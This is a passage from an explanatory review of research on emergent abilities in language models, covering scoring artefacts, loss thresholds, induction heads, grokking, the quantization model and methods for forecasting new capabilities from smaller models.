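On eight benchmarks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, the GSM8K school mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three main models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. The 28 smaller models never got far above chance on any of the four.

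Du and colleagues expressed this as a formula, in which η is the threshold and a score of 0 means random guessing:

score = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss falls. For a fixed amount of training text, larger models have lower losses, so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. That would explain the pattern in the 2022 graphs.

To check whether scoring had created the threshold, they measured the probability the models gave the right option on MMLU and C-Eval. This probability also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, however, began to improve earlier, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

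Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement does not show any ability to answer the questions. Suppose a test has four options and each is right equally often. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a model that always chooses the first option with complete confidence averages 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75. Neither model uses the questions, but the second scores better because it is less overconfident. A score therefore shows that a model can answer the questions only if it is below 0.75, and scores again fell below that level at a loss of about 2.2.

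They applied the same reasoning to four of the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer's team had rescored. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, so the smooth curves mostly showed a decline in overconfidence. To get this result, they had to assume that Schaeffer's team had divided each Brier score by the number of options. In a 2024 paper on forecasting, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to the wrong options are a large part of what makes multiple-choice scores hard to predict.

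The case for loss thresholds has limits. The team used continuous scores on only two of the four benchmarks. They scored the mathematics problems by exact match, so the p^L explanation could still apply there. On all four, the scores bent upward at the threshold and then climbed gradually. This supports the claim that a forecaster could not have extrapolated the improvement, but not the claim that it was sudden. The value of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and tokens, because losses measured on different text are not comparable.

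The multiple-choice format alone probably did not cause the threshold, since scores on RACE, a reading test with similar prompts, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the difference, because RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge from many subjects.

A flat average can also hide opposite changes on easy and hard questions. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorted questions by how well smaller models handled them and scored answers on a continuous scale. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions got worse, then better. On the easiest questions, it improved, got worse, then improved again. The average may hardly change while the two groups move in opposite directions, and it rises once both are improving. The paper found versions of this pattern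 in six datasets with reported emergent abilities.

### Partial credit requires knowing the steps

Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height the athlete can jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once that height approaches one meter. Someone who only counts successful jumps will miss the steady progress in height.

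Barak, a computer scientist, agrees that many jumps disappear in this way, but does not accept that all emergence is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, consist of steps that must all succeed. To give partial credit, a tester has to know what the steps are, and for a hard task, people may not know them until someone has solved it.

Arithmetic avoids this problem because anyone can compare an answer with the correct digits. In an earlier study, Barak and colleagues trained networks to tell whether certain digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The networks' error fell abruptly, but the parameters attached to the relevant digits had been changing gradually. The researchers could measure this gradual change only because they knew which digits mattered.

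His objection does not apply to every task without known steps. If a computer can check the final answer, as it can for many programming problems, researchers can measure a low success rate by sampling many times, without giving partial credit. If a reference solution exists, they can measure a model's loss on it. This is less informative when a problem has many good solutions, because a model might give the reference a low probability and still be able to find another. The objection is strongest for problems that nobody has solved and that current models almost never solve, including many that people would most like to forecast.

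### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that scoring explains some of the reported cases but not all of them. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal workings of networks during training. One newer study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), found abrupt switches in behavior during training even when it measured the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. Performance on ten common datasets stayed stable in that study.

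Much of this evidence comes from following one model through training, while the 2022 claim was based on comparisons of finished models of different sizes. The evidence shows that a continuous score does not always give a smooth curve, but it doesn't establish that the jumps reported in 2022 were real.

Another weakness of comparing sizes is that developers usually train only one model of each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of small models to add numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. The copies differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes their scores formed two groups, one high and one low. With only one copy at each size, the curve could have looked smooth or shown a jump, depending on which group each copy fell into.

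### How to settle a disputed case

Critics of emergence can reasonably claim that a steep exact-match curve is not evidence of a sudden change inside a model, and that a score of zero on a small test does not show that an ability is absent. Defenders of emergence can claim that a model's usefulness may change quickly, and that weaker models do no better than guessing on some exam benchmarks, even under continuous scoring. Neither side has shown that its explanation covers all 67 emergent BIG-Bench tasks.

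For any one task, an experiment could test whether a jump comes from the model or from the scoring. Researchers would choose the scoring rules before training, because choosing them afterward could create or remove a jump. For a task with written answers, they might use exact match and the loss on each token of the correct answer. For multiple choice, they would compare the probabilities of the right and wrong options with the result of guessing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends varying the prompts, removing the solved examples and separating easy questions from hard ones.

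The test would need roughly 100,000 questions to measure a success rate of one in a thousand to within about 10 percent of its value. Researchers would also need to train several copies of each model on the same text with different random starting values, and to space the model sizes closely, with each size taking about twice the training compute of the one before.

If the loss improved smoothly and exact match followed it as p^L predicts, the jump would come from the scoring. If every copy scored no better than guessing under every scoring rule until the loss reached the same value, and then began to improve, the threshold would be real. If copies of the same size split into a good group and a poor one, the apparent jump might only reflect which copy the developer had trained.

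A large AI company could now run such an experiment. Three intermediate models would divide the 14-fold gap in training compute between the two largest GPT-3 models into steps of about twofold each. Training one copy of each intermediate model would take about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost the same as the largest GPT-3 model. Training five copies of each would take about half as much compute as training Kimi K2 did.

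## Whether networks change suddenly as they learn

Researchers have found abrupt changes inside networks, which scoring rules cannot explain. Most of these findings come from small networks, and most come from following one network through its training.

### Training time and model size

The 2022 graphs compared finished models of different sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) instead describes emergent abilities as phase transitions during training.

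A skill that appears suddenly during training need not appear suddenly as models get larger. If every model acquired a skill suddenly after 5 billion tokens, every model trained on 300 billion would have it, regardless of size. There would be a jump with size only if larger models acquired the skill after fewer tokens. Suppose a small model needs 400 billion tokens to learn a skill and a large one needs 200 billion. If developers train both on 300 billion, only the large one will have the skill.

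### Induction heads

The best-known abrupt change in language models involves a transformer's attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies mostly from those with high weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers that together continue a repeated pattern.

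One test passage came from the first Harry Potter book, in which the name "Dursleys" recurs. The model processes the end of the name as two tokens, "urs" and "leys". The head in the earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "leys" carries the record "urs". When "urs" appears again, the head in the later layer, called the induction head, gives a high weight to the token with that record and makes the model more likely to predict "leys" next. This works for any repeated sequence, including random tokens, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicted "Dursley" again where the text said "Mrs Potter".

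Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4, which means the typical probability of the right token was 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, became steeper for a while, leaving a visible bump. Since the loss is an average over so many tokens, the change must have affected a large share of them.

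The team also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models cannot form the pair, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could do the same job, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated nearly all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) likewise found that loss on a small labelling task fell suddenly at the same time as these circuits formed.

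The evidence is weaker for large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies from each training run and did not remove heads from those models. Another change that happened at the same time, such as a general ability to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Induction heads also do not explain the jumps in the 2022 graphs. The gain was about the same size in small and large models, and it came within the first 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 models of every size on 300 billion tokens, so if they followed this pattern, they all had induction heads long before training ended. Yet only the largest could usually add three-digit numbers.

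### Grokking

A network can also learn its training examples long before it can handle new ones. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 97 numbers, for example, 96 + 3 gives 2. They represented each number as an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn any pattern from the equations alone.

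In their most striking case, the network trained on half of all possible division problems. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but showed little sign of solving the other half until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to solve nearly all of them. The team called this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They used addition with 113 numbers and trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned to turn each number into an angle, add the two angles, and compare the total with the angle for each possible answer. In simplified form, it gives the answer c to the sum a + b a score of

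score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

At the right answer, every cosine is 1 and the score is 5. With only one value of k, the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. Five values separate them better, because the waves add up at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. When the researchers removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than guessing. Removing all the other frequencies instead slightly improved its performance.

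Because Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could track its growth. They measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept, which shows how well the general method works by itself. They also measured the loss on the training examples with those frequencies removed, which shows how much the network still depends on memorized answers. Both measures changed gradually before the visible jump, which came at around 10,000 passes through the training examples.

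The network first memorized the examples, then built up the general method while the memorized answers were still in place. Its score on new problems jumped only when training cleared those answers away. This clearing depends on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters and so favors solutions that work with small ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the process as competition between memorizing and generalizing circuits. This account correctly predicted other effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorizing when its training continues on much less data.

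Grokking is therefore an abrupt change in performance with a gradual internal cause. Researchers could see that cause only once they knew the method the network had finally learned, so they could not have used it to forecast the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applied the approach to a wider class of mathematical operations and found similar stages, but it also raises the concern that measures designed for one task may not carry over to others.

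The delay also depends heavily on the training setup. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the network had barely enough examples to learn the rule. With more examples, performance on new problems closely tracked performance on the training problems. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Large language models usually see most of their text only once, so they have less opportunity to memorize it long before they generalize. Grokking shows that networks can change suddenly, but it is a poor model for how GPT-3 learned to add.

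### Runs of the same size with different results

When a network learns a skill abruptly, the random start of its training run matters more, because a run that has not reached the skill by the end looks like a complete failure. Such runs formed the low-scoring group in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Zhao and colleagues.

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of each model to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the number of attention heads per layer from 1 to 12. Every copy failed at the smallest sizes. Highly successful copies appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two heads per layer, which was well below the size at which most copies succeeded. As size increased further, the share of successful copies rose gradually, as did their average score.

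Suppose successful copies of a model score 90 percent, failed copies score zero, and 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent of copies succeed at five increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily from 9 to 81 percent, but a developer who trains one copy per size will often see a jump, because most copies score zero at the two smallest sizes and 90 percent at the two largest. The size at which the jump appears depends partly on luck.

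The copies still split into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so exact-match scoring did not create the split. Averaging across copies can also mislead, though. In a counting task, the successful copies kept improving as models got wider, but the average score first fell and then rose because the number of copies that succeeded changed.

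Training hundreds of full language models would have cost too much, so the team took an existing model with half a billion parameters and randomized its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on mixes of news and MMLU questions, using 80 copies for each mix.

| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Results across the copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most score near zero |
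| 10% | One group near zero, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All score around 25% or above |

Guessing gives 25 percent, so the copies near zero had not learned to answer in the required format. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached at least about 25 percent on the 10 percent mix. This is good evidence of random variation in learning the format, but weaker evidence about the knowledge the exam is meant to test.

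An experiment that trained small models from scratch on grammar comes closer to testing a real skill. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, the model has to move the main verb's "does" to the front, not "doesn't". Its training examples also fitted the wrong rule, which is to move whichever of these words comes first. Among six-layer models trained on the same mix of sentences, most followed the right rule every time and some followed the wrong one every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent, because they applied neither rule consistently.

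### Sudden learning in larger language models

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found the same randomness in the timing of learning. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. They used ten training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

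In one task, the model saw the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and had to continue with 9. Some runs of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Runs learned it at different training steps, but larger models learned it earlier on average. A jump in ability between finished models of different sizes requires this link between model size and when a model learns.

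Within a training run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the network. At the same point, some attention heads went from spreading their weights almost evenly to concentrating them on the relevant tokens. The researchers took the attention weights of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and put them into the copy just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. So the rest of the network was already nearly able to do the task, and the main thing missing was attention to the relevant tokens. Three other tasks gave similar results.

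Experiments on artificial tasks suggest why this step can be abrupt. When only a few of many tokens were relevant, training made no visible progress for a long time, and on the longest sequences it made none in 10,000 steps. The delay almost vanished when the researchers pushed the attention heads toward the relevant tokens. Using more heads also helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest this is because each head searches separately. If so, larger models have an advantage partly because they make more attempts.

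The saved copies are 1,000 steps apart. Pythia's training used about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps, so each copy was trained on roughly 2 billion more tokens than the one before, and a change that was gradual within that interval would still look sudden. All of these models are also far smaller than those in the 2022 graphs, and the tasks are much simpler than most of the abilities in dispute.

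Hong and Hong (2025) make a bolder claim on weaker evidence in a smaller study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around the 230th to 250th pass through the text, the average length of its correct words rose quickly from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters and several statistics on word use changed too, but the loss showed no sudden change.

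Hong and Hong interpret the shift as a phase transition and argue that continuous statistics rule out an effect of scoring. But they counted a word as correct only if it exactly matched a word in the training text, so steady progress on individual letters could produce a sharp rise in correct long words. Their other statistics use the same division into correct and incorrect words, so the agreement among them adds little evidence.

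### How many small jumps make a smooth curve

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that the loss curve can look smooth even if skills arrive suddenly, because averaging the loss over many examples hides frequent breakthroughs. Their method groups examples whose loss changes in similar ways during training. In arithmetic and English, it found groups that improved together and corresponded to recognizable skills.

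Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of scaling laws. It assumes that prediction depends on many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a model has either learned each one or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness depends on how often a quantum helps. The frequencies follow a power law. The k-th most common quantum is needed for a share of tokens

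p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If a token has a loss of b before the model learns the quantum it needs and a afterward, a model with the first n quanta has an average loss of about

L = a + (b − a) × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

The part above a is a power law in n. For example, let α = 0.5, b = 4 and a = 1. The table adds up the shares directly.

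| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Average loss | Fall in loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 2.85 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 24% | 1.71 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 7.6% | 1.23 | 0.0011 |
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 1.07 | 0.00004 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.02 | 0.000001 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned divides the part of the loss above 1 by about 3.2, apart from small deviations at the start. Yet the model learns each skill all at once. When it learns skill number 1,001, the probability of the right token rises from 2 to 37 percent wherever that skill is needed, but the average loss falls by only 0.00004. That is far less than the 0.02 difference Kaplan's team expected between two otherwise identical runs. A smooth loss curve is therefore not evidence against skills being learned suddenly.

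Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model ten times as large holds ten times as many skills. The number of skills grows more slowly with training text, because the model needs a minimum number of examples of each skill and the remaining skills are ever rarer. In the example above, a model trained on ten times as much text learns only 4.6 times as many skills.

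The theory also explains why models improve smoothly on some BIG-Bench tasks and abruptly on others. Improvement would be sudden on a task that needs one skill, or several of similar frequency, and steady on a task that draws on both common and rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was a version of the odd-or-even problem from Barak's study, with three relevant digits in a string of 100. The network learned each task suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the data to fit it.

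The results were less clear in real language models. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The loss fell at one particular model size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. The paper also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting them, and many groups matched a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered list. Ranked from largest to smallest, the group sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The method's uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result only weakly supports the theory.

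### Objections to the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. Since predictions of most tokens improve at several model sizes, they acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The theory can also fit almost any result, because it attributes a sharp curve to one skill and a gradual curve to many. The shape of a curve therefore cannot refute it unless researchers identify the skills beforehand.

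It also simplifies learning by treating skills as independent, although long addition presumably depends on adding single digits. It implies a fixed order of learning too, but the order and timing varied in the experiments with repeated runs. Baherwani and colleagues nevertheless see their results as support for it, since larger models acquired discrete skills faster on average. A version that allowed for varying order and timing would predict the chance that a model of a given size has a skill.

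The theory predicts that if loss falls with parameters at exponent α, it should fall with data at the smaller exponent α/(α + 1). Published scaling laws show higher data exponents than this. Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, but his team measured 0.095. Besiroglu's corrected Chinchilla constants imply 0.258, compared with a fitted value of 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory similarly underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper's alternative "Domino" model, in which learning one skill can set off the next, predicts equal exponents for parameters and steps, which is closer to published results. However, the paper does not claim that this model fully describes scaling either.

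*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) modifies the theory by making the number of skills depend on both parameters and the amount of distinct text, because rereading the same text does not supply new rare skills. Michaud and colleagues assumed a power law for the frequencies of skills, whereas *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from the difficulty of moving between solutions during training. Several mechanisms can thus produce the same smooth curve, so a good fit to the loss does not show which one is responsible.

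A stronger test would start with a list of skills and their frequencies in the training text. Researchers would predict the order in which a large model learns the skills, train several copies of it, and save them often enough to distinguish a fast but gradual change from a jump. They would also check whether disabling the circuit for one skill worsens predictions of the tokens that need it without affecting the others.

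Michaud and colleagues suggested averaging the loss over several runs to see whether an apparent jump was only noise. But the average would look smooth even if every run jumped, as long as the jumps came at different times. Detecting such jumps would require comparing the runs individually. If the theory is right, the loss on tokens that need a single skill should be either high or low in nearly every run.

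## Whether a new ability can be forecast from smaller models

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent partly because nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. Since 2023, several teams have tested this claim by making forecasts and then checking them against larger models. Their longest extrapolations started from small models that already succeeded occasionally. When every small model was still near chance, forecasts worked only for models trained with a few times more compute.

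### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. A forecaster trains several small models and fits a scaling law to their losses, which gives the expected loss of a larger model. The forecaster then fits a curve relating the small models' losses to their benchmark scores, and reads off the score at the expected loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical form of this curve:

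score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Here a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models.

In the first step, a small error in the predicted loss can become a large error in the predicted score. Suppose a benchmark asks for ten-token answers and scores them by exact match, so the score is about e^(−10ℓ), where ℓ is the loss per token. If the forecaster overestimates ℓ by 0.05, they will predict a score of about 30 percent when the true score is 50 percent.

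In the second step, the curve relating loss to scores may change shape beyond the range of the small models. On some exams, for example, scores stay at chance until the loss falls to a threshold. The curve also depends on the training data. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with equal loss have about equal abilities even if they differ in size, design or number of training tokens, but only if they were trained on the same data. Developers often change the data between models, so a curve fitted to earlier models may not hold for later ones.

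Forecasters compare models trained on different text by measuring every model's loss on one common text, and the choice of common text can reverse the result. Lourie and colleagues tested models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, on questions asked in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code.

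### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known forecast appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks. For this it used models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it registered the predictions before training ended. The formula was

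average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is training compute, α and k are constants, and the average runs over the problems. To see what this implies, suppose that a thousandfold increase in compute divides the left side by ten. A typical pass rate of 1 percent would then rise to 63 percent, which would look like a jump on a small test.

OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group and called those predictions very accurate, but gave no figure for the error. It reported that the predictions were almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

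OpenAI also restricted the formula to problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. The forecast is therefore good evidence that a developer can predict how success goes from rare to common, even over a thousandfold increase in compute. It doesn't show whether a developer can predict success on problems that small models never solve.

OpenAI identified one task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong trend. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Among earlier OpenAI models, the larger ones did do worse on it, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

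### Counting very rare successes

OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues attempted a similar forecast in the open, on a much smaller scale. They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used their method of repeated sampling, with up to 100,000 attempts per question. They assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls toward zero as a power law, which gives

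success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters. They fitted the constants c and α to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the success rate of the 2.4-billion model.

One version of the forecast used one curve per benchmark. Another used a separate curve for each question and averaged the results, because a model may have nearly mastered the easy questions while still failing almost all the hard ones. For questions with too few successes to fit a curve, the team estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer. The errors below are percentages of the actual success rate.

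| Test | Actual success rate | Error, one curve | Error, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | −8.7% | +19% |

The paper's abstract gives the error as 0.05 percent, the best of these eight results. The extrapolation was also short. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took about 2.6 times the training compute, since the team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. Still, when success rates were well below 1 percent, the team predicted them to within a fifth of their value, including on Emoji Movie, which other researchers had cited as an emergent task.

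The formula failed on another set of eight tasks, in which models had to continue unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the data.

Hu and colleagues proved that the need for several reasoning steps cannot explain this acceleration. If each step's success rate follows the formula, the easy steps raise the overall success rate at first, but the hardest step later holds it back, so growth slows. They suggested instead that a network may contain several circuits that can solve the same task. The made-up numbers below show how this could mislead a forecaster.

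| Relative model size | Success rate of circuit A | Success rate of circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.17% | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 0.64% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 28% |

Both circuits follow the formula exactly. A forecaster who had only the two smallest models would see circuit A's successes and predict 1.8 percent for the largest model, which would reach at least 28 percent. Better measurement would hardly help, because circuit B succeeds only about three times in a million attempts in the second-smallest model. However, the evidence for this explanation is weak. The team showed that a formula with two circuits fits the five tasks better, but adding constants to a formula usually improves its fit.

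### Predicting one test from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, trained no models at all. They collected the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families and found that three combined measures accounted for about 97 percent of the variation. The first, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80 percent. They then predicted the score p on a new task from the three measures S₁, S₂ and S₃:

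ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

The constants β and α come from fitting the formula to weaker models. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near a perfect score.

In the standard test, Ruan's team fitted the formula to 47 models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The strongest of these used about 75 times as much training compute as the limit. The forecasts were accurate on two tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They were also accurate on three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication, although the team had to lower the compute limit for these two because many models below it already scored almost perfectly. Forecasts based on training compute alone had much larger errors.

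With dozens of models, scores on these tasks appeared to rise in a smooth S-curve, whereas four or five models spread over the same range could have suggested a jump. The team also predicted GPT-4's scores on two agent benchmarks using only models that scored much lower. Agents are programs that carry out tasks over many steps.

Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for the four emergent tasks remained accurate. The forecast for school mathematics problems that models answered without writing out their reasoning was somewhat inaccurate, but still better than one based on compute.

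These are real forecasts for new models, but the formula needs each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks, which are available only once the model exists. The results therefore show that supposedly emergent abilities follow from other measurable abilities. To forecast a model before training it, a developer would also have to predict the three measures from compute. This may be possible, because the measures rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of compute within a family, but it would bring back some of the error that the method avoids.

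### Fine-tuning models that are still at chance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on a harder case, in which every available model is at or near chance. They used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher loss than an ordinary one, so weaker models can show the ability. The more examples it gets, the earlier this happens. The team measured the threshold for different numbers of examples and extrapolated down to the handful that fit in a prompt:

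E = k × (ln D)^α + C

E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, α and C are constants.

They fitted this formula to saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and checked the result against copies of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold, and the forecasts for all four benchmarks did. The team then removed the most capable 3-billion-parameter copies to see how early the method would have worked.

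| Benchmark | Subject | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exams in 57 subjects | 4.3× |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 3.9× |
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 1.9× |

The tolerance of 0.1 is generous at these distances. By the original Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens would need about 4.5 times as much compute to lower its loss by 0.1, which is slightly more than the longest lead in the table. This comparison is rough because the formula was fitted to other text. The main forecasts, which used all the 3-billion-parameter copies, fell well within the tolerance. The earliest forecasts were less dependable, and on GSM8K one forecast narrowly failed between two that succeeded.

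Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this forecast, because Meta released no larger Llama 2 model trained on the same data.

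It is unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that more training would have brought anyway, or bring out something the model could already do. The method also needs solved examples. Another approach, which avoids fine-tuning, is to find simpler tasks on which small models' scores correlate with later success on the hard task. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers who used such proxy tasks found emergent abilities harder to predict than others, but not completely unpredictable.

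### The wrong options on a multiple-choice test

Many benchmarks that forecasters care about are multiple choice, and a good forecast of the loss is not enough to predict scores on them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem to the probability that models give to wrong options. The invented example below has one question, and the right answer is A. Each model's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some probability goes to tokens that are not among the options.

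| | Small model | Large model, case 1 | Large model, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A (right) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of B | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probability of C | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Probability of D | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Loss on A | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| A's share of the four options | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Marked correct? | yes | no | yes |

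In both cases, the large model gives the right answer, A, twice the probability that the small one did, as a scaling law for the loss might have predicted. But in case 1 the probability of option B has grown even more, so the model now gets the question wrong. The Brier score, which is supposed to change more smoothly, also gets worse. A forecaster who knew only the future probability of A could not tell the two cases apart.

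To measure the effect, the team tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they checked how closely the score tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90 percent of questions. When the team instead measured the right answer's share of the probability among the available options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the percentage further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

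Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift of probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with the right answer's probability, but can differ by several powers of ten even when the right answer's probability is the same. This approach has not yet been shown to improve forecasts.

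### How often scores follow a regular curve

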